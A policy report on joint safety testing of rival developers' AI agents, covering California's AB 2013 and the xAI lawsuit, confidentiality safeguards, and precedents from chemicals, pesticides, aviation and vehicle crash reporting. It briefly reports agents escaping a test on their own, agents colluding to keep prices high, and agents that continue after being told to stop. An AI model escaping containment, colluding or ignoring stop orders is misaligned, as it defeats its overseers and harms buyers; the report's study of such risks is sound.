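Courts have begun to apply these ideas to AI in a dispute over a California law, AB 2013. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop their generative AI systems released since January 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data, the amount, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

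Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 over the state's training data law. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" and that forcing it to describe them would be a taking. It also claimed that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech.

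On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He accepted that datasets, and details about them, could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he found that xAI had pleaded its case in a "generalized, abstract" way, so its takings claim was unlikely to succeed as it stood. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* reports that he didn't rule out a better version of the claim.

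xAI appealed the ruling, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. The judges seemed sceptical of its challenge and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI reports that one judge also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

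xAI has one point in its favour under *Monsanto*. As Sokhansanj notes, AB 2013 covers models released before it existed, so their developers had less warning than they would have about future ones. xAI also told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect. On the other side, OpenAI and Anthropic have published general summaries without suing. That makes it harder for xAI to argue that nobody can comply without giving away something valuable.

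One lesson of the March ruling is that a government planning a joint test should require any developer that objects to identify the secret it would lose. "Our transcripts are confidential" is too vague, but "the seller's private instructions, which include our discount formula, appear at the top of each record" identifies what the tester could remove. California's SB 53, a separate law on the safety of advanced AI, already lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, according to Sokhansanj. The regulator should still see the unredacted version, because otherwise a developer could hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

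Sokhansanj warns that if xAI won on its First Amendment claim, its arguments would also threaten other AI transparency laws, as well as financial and environmental disclosure rules. A law that made developers publish joint-test results could then face the same challenge, though a duty to report privately to a regulator might be easier to defend.

### Terms of use

Developers' terms can hinder a joint test even when nobody wants to copy a model. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), a study of how models reveal their reasoning, left out closed commercial models partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict reverse engineering, automated extraction of outputs, and training competing models on those outputs. Its results cover only models with public weights, although many people use closed ones.

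The ban on training is awkward for a joint test because the participants are supposed to learn from the results. Suppose A receives 30 records of failed laptop negotiations and trains its purchasing agent on them so that it asks what "deadline" means. Those records contain B's messages, so A has trained a competing product on B's outputs. The written terms might forbid this even if B does not object. The testing agreement should allow each company to use the records to correct failures, and should list any uses that remain prohibited, such as general training.

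A developer's contracts with its customers can also limit what it shares. An insurer, for example, may have agreed to use a model only if the developer keeps no record of the insurer's conversations with it. The developer then has no logs of those conversations to share, and can't promise any without renegotiating the contract.

### Personal data

Real logs contain personal information that neither developer needs. In a school district's laptop order, for example, a teacher might explain that a pupil with poor eyesight needs a larger screen. Removing the pupil's name might not be enough, because staff at a small school would still know who the pupil was. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for sharing such a message, and health information gets extra protection.

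Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns gives examples of sensitive data that users disclosed without knowing that Anthropic would receive it. Xiaomi relayed its own users' conversations to Claude, in at least a dozen languages, and these contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. An engineer who thought he was using Moonshot's model exposed live passwords and keys belonging to several large Chinese companies.

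Invented orders avoid the problem, but they may be less realistic. As a compromise, each developer could write new scenarios based on its own logs that keep the original confusion but use invented people. If the tester only wants to know which agents interact most often, each developer can report counts.

Two companies can also look for matching records without showing each other the text. The Center for a New American Security has suggested that developers share "hashed prompts" to detect distillation, according to Just Security. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and identical texts give identical codes. A and B could compare codes to see whether the same malicious price list had reached both their agents. But the method fails if the attacker changes a single word, and anyone who has the code for a short text can use it to check guesses at what the text says.

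### Lawsuits

A joint test creates a written record of what a developer knew. Suppose the test shows that A's purchasing agent reveals the most it will pay in 3% of negotiations, and A releases the agent anyway. A school district that later overpays for laptops could sue, demand the report, and argue that A sold a product it knew to be faulty. A judge can keep the report's trade secrets from the public, but the district's lawyers would still read it. Holland & Knight lists private lawsuits and trade secrets among the risks for developers that coordinate on safety.

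This fear gives developers a reason not to test, because a company that never runs the test has less to hand over in a lawsuit. But lawsuits also push companies to fix the problems they find. If the law kept every test result out of court, A could learn about the 3%, do nothing, and leave the district to pay.

### Export controls and theft

Export rules can interrupt a test that is legal when it begins. The American controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June lasted 18 days, according to Just Security. A British institute in the middle of a month-long test would have had to stop or wait for permission. Export controls can also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export. A host should check where its staff come from and where its computers are, and the testing agreement should specify who applies for a licence.

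The weights of an unreleased model are the most damaging thing to lose. A developer can stop sending transcripts if a rival obtains a few, but it can't recover stolen weights, and the thief can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. Storing the weights in more places increases the risk of theft.

A host for unreleased agents has to secure its facility against the agents as well as against thieves and other outsiders. Irregular's test environments were open to the internet by mistake, and in July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test on their own.

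### Which safeguards answer which fears

When a tester has access through an interface, it sends requests to the model while the weights stay on the developer's own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models this way in 2025. This arrangement addresses the developer's concern about losing the weights and lets it cut off access at any time, but the tester can still learn from the outputs. The developer can also see the tester's scenarios in its logs and could train its model on them before the next round. The tester can ask the developer not to keep those logs, but then the developer can't check whether the tester is misusing its access.

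A neutral host can run the test so that neither company has to hand secrets directly to a rival. UK AISI's work with seven models from several developers is a partial precedent, although it tested each one separately. If the host reaches the models through interfaces and B's model runs on B's computers, messages from A's purchasing agent end up there too, because B's model has to read them to reply. The host can prevent this by running both models on its own machines, but then both developers have to send it their weights. In either arrangement, the host may also be able to keep each agent's hidden reasoning separate from the messages, which protects the most valuable part of the transcript.

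Secure hardware can let the companies avoid this choice. Some chips can keep a program and its data encrypted while in use, so even the machine's owner can't read them. Before the test, A and B inspect the code that will run the negotiation. The chip then signs a statement of which code it has loaded, and each company sends the key to its encrypted weights only if it is the code they agreed on. The code releases the failure rate and perhaps a few records, then deletes the rest.

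OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a version of this with Anthropic and the British institute, using GPT-2, an old and very small model, as a stand-in. The pilot is evidence that the basic procedure works, but a current model needs many chips working together, and a joint test needs two such models. Secure hardware addresses the fear that the host will look at or steal the weights, but the companies still have to trust the chip maker, and attackers have repeatedly found flaws in earlier secure chips. The hardware also doesn't protect secrets in the records that the code releases.

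Companies can limit the use of those records by keeping the staff who read them separate from product teams. In mergers, companies often give sensitive data to a "clean team" that has no role in setting prices or designing products. Three safety engineers at A could read the failed negotiations and tell the product team only to "ask for both the dispatch date and the arrival date". This separation might count as an internal control of the kind the Banks and Schiff bill would require. But B can't check whether A's engineers keep the rest confidential, and those engineers may change jobs. A start-up with ten employees may not have enough staff for a separate team.

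Outside evaluators are a more credible way to keep each company's secrets from the other. In the closest pilot so far, METR read the messages and reasoning of OpenAI's agents after the July attack and published its findings. Dario Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators with ongoing access much like an employee's, and Holland & Knight notes that he compared them to the officials who work inside large banks. With an evaluator at each company, neither company's weights or hidden reasoning would have to leave its premises. The two evaluators would compare notes and report only the cause of a failure. They would need both companies' permission, and a developer could still worry about an evaluator who later joined a rival.

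Publishing only aggregate results protects nearly everything in the table at the start of this section, and the Bank of England's crisis exercise shows that competitors will provide sensitive data on that basis. However, a change in an average can reveal a single developer's result. Suppose a host reports that 11 developers' agents have an average failure rate of 2%. A twelfth developer joins, the others' rates stay the same, and the average rises to 2.5%. The newcomer's rate must be (12 × 2.5) − (11 × 2), or 8%. The host should therefore update its figures only when several developers join or leave. With only two developers, an average is not useful because each would know its own agent's part in the failures and could work out the other's.

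Aggregate results also don't show a developer what to fix. A developer could learn that 3% of negotiations fail without learning that the word "deadline" causes the failures. A host might publish the average and privately give each developer a short description of its own agent's failures, as the Bank of England did for some of its participants.

A first test of ordinary commercial agents would not need most of these precautions. The host could use released models with their safeguards on, invented orders, and no hidden reasoning, and give the failed transcripts to a few named engineers at each company. That would leave very little to steal and no customers' data to protect. The risk of lawsuits would remain, because a court can order the host to hand over its records, just as it can order A to, and no chip or confidentiality agreement can prevent that.

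## Laws and schemes under which rivals share safety data

Chemical makers, pesticide companies, airlines and car makers have raised many of the same objections, fearing that competitors would profit from tests they had paid for and that officials or plaintiffs would use the results against them. Governments still got them to hand over safety data. Chemical, pesticide and automated-vehicle companies share it under legal orders, while American airlines pool their data voluntarily in return for protection from punishment.

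### Chemicals in the EU

Under the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. Several companies often sell the same substance, and separate tests would kill many animals to learn the same thing. REACH therefore forbids companies from repeating a study on vertebrates that another company has already submitted.

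*Objectives and general rules* (2015), the relevant part of the regulation, sets out the procedure. A newcomer first asks ECHA whether anyone has registered the substance in the past 12 years. If someone has, ECHA puts the two companies in touch. The newcomer must request any animal study it needs and may request other studies. Both companies must then "make every effort" to agree on terms.

If a newcomer and the owner of a study can't agree on sharing it, the newcomer can complain to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a month after learning the owner's name. ECHA then has another month to let the newcomer rely on the study, provided the newcomer proves it has paid a share of the cost. An owner who wants more money can sue in a national court. The owner can argue about the price but can't use the study to keep a competitor off the market. Once a study has been on file for 12 years, other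 companies can use it to register without paying.

The duty to share covers technical data about the substance. Companies must not exchange production volumes, sales or market shares, and they get no exemption from competition law.

The cost-sharing rules are strict because a study's owner could otherwise demand a ruinous price. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) requires companies to list the cost of each study and of the paperwork, and to agree on a formula for dividing these costs and a way to refund earlier members when others join. Each company pays only for data that its own registration requires. If the companies can't agree on a formula, they pay equal shares.

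ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022) gives an example in which seven companies need a study worth €210,000 that one of them already owns. Each company's share, including the owner's, is €30,000, so the other six pay the owner €180,000 in total. If an eighth company then registers, it pays the new equal share of €26,250, and each of the first seven ends up €3,750 better off.

A company with a weaker study of its own can get a discount. In another of ECHA's examples, one of the seven has an older study worth €140,000. It makes up only the difference in value, so its initial share is

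€30,000 × (210,000 − 140,000) ÷ 210,000 = €10,000

All seven companies split the remaining €20,000 equally, adding €2,857 to each share. The company with the older study pays €12,857, and the five with no study pay €32,857 each. ECHA presents this as one possible method. It insists that cost sharing isn't a way to make a profit, and it tells owners not to charge latecomers extra without a good reason.

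Some cost-sharing formulas depend on facts that competitors shouldn't see. If companies want to divide costs by sales, for example, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) recommends a trustee, an independent person or firm that signs a confidentiality agreement. Each company gives its sales figures only to the trustee and receives an invoice for its own share. The trustee can publish a total if it combines at least three companies' figures, but must not discuss the total with several companies at once. A company that wants to hide its interest in a substance can send a representative to negotiate under the representative's own name.

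The European Chemicals Agency says that the studies companies have to share generally contain no technical secrets. A study of whether a solvent irritates the skin, for example, doesn't explain how to make it cheaply. If a document does contain secrets, a company can let rivals read it only in a supervised room, or ask a neutral expert to assess it. A company can also submit some of its data separately if sharing would expose commercially sensitive information and cause it substantial harm.

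### How well the chemicals rules have worked

The European Commission said in its 2016 regulation that companies had not used the sharing rules to their full potential and that small and medium-sized firms had suffered most. These firms make up 95% of the EU's chemical companies, or about 27,600, according to *REACH* by Gubbels, Pelkmans and Schrefler (2013). Gubbels and colleagues thought that many of the original fears about the burden on small firms were coming true, and they wanted official guidance on competition law for the forums in which companies shared data.

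Companies share the cost of only the data they need, which makes the scheme cheaper for some small firms because REACH requires less data for smaller quantities. In one of ECHA's invented examples, a company that handles over 1,000 tonnes a year pays €251,300 for access to the shared file, and one that handles under 100 tonnes pays €10,550. A small firm still has to read the agreement, check the itemised bill and decide whether to dispute it.

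Few data-sharing disputes reach a formal decision. Companies had filed many thousands of registrations under REACH, but ECHA had issued only 25 dispute decisions when Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions* summarised them. Companies most often objected to unexplained costs, prices that ignored the quantity a company handled, and annual price rises. There may be few decisions partly because some firms paid when they couldn't afford to argue. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell complained that, before ECHA published its decisions, companies had little guidance on how to negotiate or whether a claim would succeed.

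ECHA doesn't always side with the newcomer. In December 2018, it rejected a claim from a company that had made too little effort to contact the data's owner. Delay by owners is a more persistent problem. In August 2023 and January 2024, ECHA ruled for newcomers who had faced unjustified waits for a draft agreement. An owner who also ignores ECHA gains little, because ECHA then decides on the newcomer's evidence alone.

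Sharing also spreads any faults in the data to every company that relies on them. In 2025, ECHA made 214 checks covering about 1,200 registrations and sent 208 requests for more data, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). It judged 70% of the replies it received that year sufficient. ECHA tends to check substances it is worried about, so these figures probably make the average file look worse than it is. Its checks since 2009 have covered 23.5% of all files, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

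Companies are worst at keeping the data current. Food Packaging Forum, a non-profit, cites a 2019 finding that 18% of companies had broken the duty to update their registrations and 55% had no system for updating them. Once registered, companies had little incentive to keep contributing. ECHA was still reporting late updates this year, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). This record is discouraging for AI because an AI agent's behaviour changes much faster than a solvent's hazards.

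The Commission was more positive about the regulation as a whole, of which data sharing is one part. Its 2018 review, reproduced by EU Monitor, found that costs had exceeded the expected €1.7 billion but seemed justified by potential health and environmental benefits of around €100 billion over 25 to 30 years.

### Pesticides in the United States

American pesticide law temporarily stops competitors from relying on a study without permission from the company that paid for it, then lets them rely on it if they offer to pay. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, the original company's data on a pesticide with a new active ingredient is protected in this way for ten years after the pesticide's first registration. Competitors must offer to pay for any data they use that was submitted within the past 15 years.

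If a company submits its studies in 2020 and the EPA registers the product in 2022, a competitor must get the company's permission to use the data or submit its own studies until 2032. From 2032 to 2035, the competitor can use the data if it offers to pay, and after that it can use the data for free. The EPA can extend the exclusive period by up to three years if the company adds minor uses, such as treating a crop that few farmers grow.

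If the two companies haven't agreed on the payment, or on a way to settle it, within 90 days of the offer, either can call in an arbitrator through a federal mediation service. The arbitrator's decision is final unless someone proves fraud or other misconduct. Both sides have a strong reason to cooperate, because an owner who refuses to take part loses the right to payment and an applicant who refuses loses the registration. The EPA can't delay its decision on the new product because of the payment dispute.

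The statute contains no formula for the payment. If the tests cost $10 million, one arbitrator might split the bill equally and award $5 million. Another might award $1 million because the newcomer expects only a tenth of the sales. The owner could argue that the data are worth more than either sum because they let the newcomer start selling years earlier. REACH avoids some of this argument by tying payment to cost.

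Pesticide makers challenged the scheme in the Supreme Court twice. In *Monsanto*, they claimed that the government was taking their property. In *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), they argued that the Constitution entitled them to have a court, not an arbitrator, decide what competitors owed them. The Court held that because Congress had created the right to payment as part of a programme for regulating pesticides, it could send disputes to arbitrators and leave courts only a limited review. Courts can still enforce an arbitrator's award. ELR's *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002) summarises a case in which a federal court held that it could do so against a company that had relied on a rival's data.

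The EPA can also order new tests on a pesticide already on sale, and must notify every company registered to sell it. Each company has 90 days to show that it is taking steps to get the data. The companies may run the tests jointly or share the cost, and any company that pays a share can examine and rely on the results. If they agree to cooperate but can't settle the terms within another 60 days, any of them can start arbitration. The EPA can suspend the registration of a company that does nothing.

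ECHA has a similar power. When it asks for more data on a substance that several companies have registered, the companies get 90 days to choose who will run the test. If they can't agree, ECHA picks one of them and the others contribute to the cost. Under both laws, the regulator specifies the data it needs and leaves the companies to organise the work, but a disagreement between them doesn't stop the test.

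### Airlines

In 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and nearly hit a ridge. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA opened a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days and has had a clean record for the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

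The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) began in 2007 and combines much larger collections of data. Airlines contribute their planes' flight-recorder readings and their employees' reports. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds and analyses this information alongside the FAA's own radar and weather data. By the late 2010s, ASIAS had more than 40 member airlines, which flew nearly all American commercial airline traffic.

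An airline can see its own results and the combined results for the industry, but not those of a named competitor. For example, if its planes set off terrain warnings on 3 in 1,000 approaches to an airport and the industry's rate is the same, the approach itself probably needs changing. If the industry's rate is 0.5 in 1,000, the airline should look at its own training. A board of FAA and industry representatives decides which questions MITRE studies.

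Airlines joined because the government had limited how it could use the data. FAA rules bar officials from using flight recordings from an approved programme to punish the airline or its crew, except for crimes and deliberate acts. Congress also exempted the data from public records requests. The data is less protected in lawsuits. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal judge ordered the airline to give its pilots' safety reports to lawyers for the victims' families.

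An industry and government team that now uses ASIAS estimates that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. This record is consistent with data sharing improving safety, but it can't show how much ASIAS contributed. Most of the fall in risk came before ASIAS was properly running, and warning systems and pilot training also improved over the same years.

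Having the data also does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched records from before the collision and found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near that airport.

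### Automated vehicles

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered car makers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers driverless taxis as well as systems that steer and brake while a driver supervises. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, but NHTSA extended this to five days in June 2025.

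Reports go to NHTSA, which publishes most of the contents. Companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Waymo has generally made its written accounts public. Tesla had its accounts withheld in the first years of the order, so readers could learn that a Tesla had hit something, and roughly where, but not what maneuver the car was making.

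These statistics could make a company look more dangerous simply because its monitoring detected more crashes. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Tesla had many of these cars on the road and could detect crashes remotely, while some competitors learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA also didn't collect the number of miles driven with the systems on, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

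A legal duty to report safety data doesn't ensure full disclosure. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and a further $500,000 to settle a criminal charge. NHTSA could punish the omission because the crash had left physical evidence, including video.

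### Agents that differ and data that age

| Scheme | Must companies take part? | Who receives the data | Who pays | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (REACH) | Yes, to sell in the EU | ECHA and companies registering the same substance | Everyone who needs the study | Sales, volumes and some technical details |
| US pesticides | Yes, to sell in the US | The EPA | Companies that rely on another's data | Manufacturing secrets |
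| ASIAS | No | MITRE | The FAA and the airlines | Which airline a result came from |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | Yes | NHTSA, then the public | Each company pays for its own reports | Up to three items, if the company asks |

REACH requires companies to share data only if they sell the same substance, not merely a similar one, and they must establish the match before sharing. Two developers' agents would never meet that standard. A buyer would learn almost nothing about Company B's purchasing agent from a study showing that Company A's protects its price ceiling.

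However, a joint test of A's buyer and B's seller is a single study of both products, and both developers need the result, so they could reasonably split the cost. At the illustrative $2 per run used earlier, 1,000 runs for each of the 66 pairs of twelve models would cost $132,000, or $11,000 per developer.

An eighth chemical company lowered everyone's share because it needed a study that already existed. A thirteenth AI developer would raise everyone's costs, because it creates 12 new pairs, which cost $24,000 to test. If each pair splits its cost, the newcomer pays $12,000 and every existing developer pays another $1,000. Updates also add costs for other developers. Among 12 developers, each change to A's model requires retesting 11 pairs for $22,000, and companies that have changed nothing pay half of that. Charging A the whole amount would be fairer to the others, but it might also make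 A slower to release a safety fix. The cost of a reference set is more like that of a chemical study, because it doesn't rise much when another developer joins.

These time limits are too long for AI. A chemical company may wait two months for ECHA's permission, and a pesticide company must usually wait 90 days before it can ask for an arbitrator. If developers update their models four times a year, A's agent could be obsolete before the companies have agreed on terms. The stalling that newcomers complain about under REACH would be even more effective. A ten-year exclusive right to test results would be worthless after the first few months, although scenarios and scoring software might stay useful for a year or two.

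The pesticide law limits delay by letting the work go ahead before payment is settled. A regulator could likewise order A and B to supply their agents within two weeks and send any dispute over costs to an arbitrator afterwards. A power like the EPA's to call on every registered company at once would also be useful if a failure seemed to affect all purchasing agents. But American AI developers generally have no registration to suspend, so a law that copied this power would need some other penalty.

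ASIAS is a better model for sharing records of what happens after release, since its members don't need identical products. But airlines have an advantage because they fly many of the same planes into the same airports. A plane's speed and height mean the same thing at every company, whereas a log of a negotiation is a long text with many details of a customer's affairs. Developers would first have to define a few events precisely, such as an agent spending more than its owner allowed or two agents exchanging 100 messages without a decision. Each developer could then search its own logs and send only the counts to a neutral operator.

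AI developers' incentives also differ from airlines'. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, so each has some interest in its competitors' safety. But if developer B's sales agent gets a reputation for misreading orders, developer A may win B's customers. A promise not to punish companies for what they disclose would also have to be convincing, because the export controls that followed Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5 would make a sensible company hesitate to disclose a weakness voluntarily.

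Crash reporting requires the least cooperation, because each company reports to the regulator and never has to deal with a rival. It would also suit interaction failures in one respect, because when two companies' driverless cars collide, both must report and NHTSA can compare their accounts. An AI regulator could require both developers to report a serious failure between their agents and to name the other model if they know it. The deployer may have to report too, since it often knows more than the developer about whom its agent was dealing with.

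It is hard to define which AI failures developers should report, because many are less obvious than a car crash. A school district that pays $390 for a laptop may never find out that it would have paid $350 if AI agents had not colluded. A reporting duty could cover only failures that somebody can recognise, such as a loss above a fixed sum or an agent that kept going after a person told it to stop. It would miss almost all quiet collusion, so joint tests would still have to look for it.

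A regulator should also avoid the gaps in NHTSA's data. It would need the number of transactions as well as the number of failures, or the developer with the best monitoring would again look the worst. It could let a company keep its prompts and customers' names out of the published report but still require a plain account of what the two agents did, because other developers can't check their own agents for a fault if its description is redacted.

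## Choosing between a mandate, an incentive and neither

Developers may run too few joint tests even when the law allows them, because they pay for the tests while other people get much of the benefit. How strongly a government should respond depends on how much of the harm the developers themselves would bear.

### Who pays for a test and who gains from it

Suppose a joint test of Company A's purchasing agent and Company B's sales agent costs 10 units of money and prevents expected losses of 30. Society gains 20, so somebody should run the test. But A and B may bear only a small part of the losses. They lose a few customers and settle a few claims, while the school district overpays and the supplier takes back laptops that arrived too late.

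If each developer would bear 6 of the 30, neither will pay the full 10 for the test. If they split the cost, both gain, because each pays 5 to save 6. The government then only has to keep other obstacles small. Legal advice costing 3 would stop the test, because the total cost of 13 would exceed the 12 that A and B save together. A letter from the Justice Department saying it has no objection could therefore do as much good as a subsidy.

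If each developer would bear only 4 of the harm, the test would save them 8 between them. That is less than its cost of 10, so no agreement between them would make it worthwhile. A grant of 3 would, because A and B would then pay 7 to save 8. A legal duty would also get the test done, but it would leave them 2 worse off between them. A legislature could instead make developers liable for more of the harm. If that raised each developer's share from 4 to 6, the test would save them 12, and they would have a reason to run it without a grant or a duty.

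A deal also becomes harder to reach as more companies join. Suppose a shared reference set costs 60 to build and would save each of twelve developers 6. Split equally, it costs them 5 each. But a developer that can use the published set for free would rather let the other eleven pay, and they would still gain at about 5.45 each. If three developers try this, the other nine would have to pay 6.67 each, which is more than they would save, so they give up. Even if companies have a clear long-term commercial incentive to put safety first when agents interact, as an article in Tech Policy Press argues, each is tempted to leave the work to its competitors when the whole industry shares that interest.

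A duty can waste money too. Suppose twelve models form 66 pairs and each pair costs 10 to test. Testing six of the pairs would prevent losses of 30 each, and testing the other 60 would prevent losses of 1 each. Testing only the six would cost 60 and prevent losses of 180, while testing all 66 would cost 660 and prevent losses of 240. A law that covered every pair would therefore cost more than it saved.

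These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones to replace them. The most uncertain is the 30. If tests with copies of one model find nearly all the same failures, a joint test prevents almost no additional ones and wastes engineers' time even if it is free.

### What current laws and agreements require

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a joint test, but it doesn't require one. The American laws barely address the subject.

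| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of developers | Interaction with other AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Risk assessment and evaluations, some by outsiders | Listed as a source of risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | Only an exclusion for some harm "in combination with other software" |
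| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The same exclusion |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in 2027, with most duties from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | The same exclusion |
| California SB 813 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Nothing compulsory | Depends on the standard an auditor uses |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill under revision | Incident reports, and audits of AI that helps to build AI | None reported |
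| Secure AI Development Act | Senate bill | Testing before deployment | None reported |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None in the announced milestones |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The chapter's list of possible sources of large-scale, or "systemic", risk includes a model's tendency towards "colluding" with other AI systems, "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, and interactions with them in general.

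A company that signs must consider these sources when it identifies risks, then evaluate the model for each risk it finds. The evaluations must match how customers will use the model, including its tools and surrounding software. A regulator could argue that a realistic test of a negotiating agent needs another company's agent to negotiate with. The developer could answer that a copy or a script is close enough, since the chapter accepts simulations. The chapter also limits systemic risks to those with a significant impact on the EU market, which would exclude a few overpriced laptops but might include agents that kept prices high across a whole industry.

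The chapter's rules on outside evaluators may be more useful. Once a model is on sale, the company must usually give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must not train on the test data without the evaluators' permission. An evaluator with this access to both A's and B's models would have nearly everything a joint test needs. The chapter doesn't say whether the evaluator may connect the two models, but the EU's AI Office could settle that in guidance, without a new law.

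California's SB 53, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but the framework has to address only "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control.

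If A's agent overpays by $40 on each of 500 laptops, the school district loses $20,000. Losses would reach $1 billion only after 50,000 such orders, and each would be a separate incident. The law also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute. A couldn't use this exclusion if its agent materially contributed to the failure, but it could dispute at length which agent did.

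Two details of SB 53 could still help. First, a developer's framework must describe how the developer takes account of national standards and industry best practice, which would include any standard NIST published for joint tests. Any joint test that a developer promised in its framework would also become a legal commitment. Second, giving an outsider access to a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so A could give a neutral host an unreleased agent without having to produce the report required for a release.

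New York and Illinois followed what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), both states give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that went forward for a final vote, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to test any model, alone or together with another.

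According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a de facto national standard. If other states adopt the template unchanged, their laws will have the same gap.

California's governor approved a second law, SB 813, on September 9, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework in which the state sets requirements for independent organisations that assess AI systems. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have let these organisations assess models against an "advanced safety standard". Such a standard could include a joint test if someone wrote one.

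Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so a state could probably keep a joint-testing duty. A broader draft that the two representatives released in June would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. Lau and colleagues also report that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would supplement its testing framework with a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, though Democrats will control both houses of the next one.

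The White House accord has the nearest deadlines. Its signatories, which include Nvidia, also promised internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA. These milestones concern each company's control of its own models, and the government can't fine a company that misses them.

### Six instruments compared

| Instrument | Who pays | Whom it reaches | How the government enforces it |
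|---|---|---|---|
| Testing duty | Developers | Every company the law covers | Fines, or limits on sales |
| Comply-or-explain | Developers, but less | Every company the law covers | Fines for silence or false statements |
| Purchasing conditions | Suppliers, and buyers through higher prices | Companies that want public contracts | It ends the contract |
| Liability protection | People who can no longer sue | Developers that fear lawsuits | Courts refuse protection to those that didn't test |
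| Public test facility | Taxpayers | Volunteers, and any model that anyone can buy or download | It can't compel anyone |
| Grants | Taxpayers | Developers that apply | It asks for the money back |

A testing mandate has the widest coverage if the penalty is large enough. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Lau and colleagues report that the federal draft released in June would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Refusing a test for 30 days could then cost $30 million, which few companies would think worthwhile.

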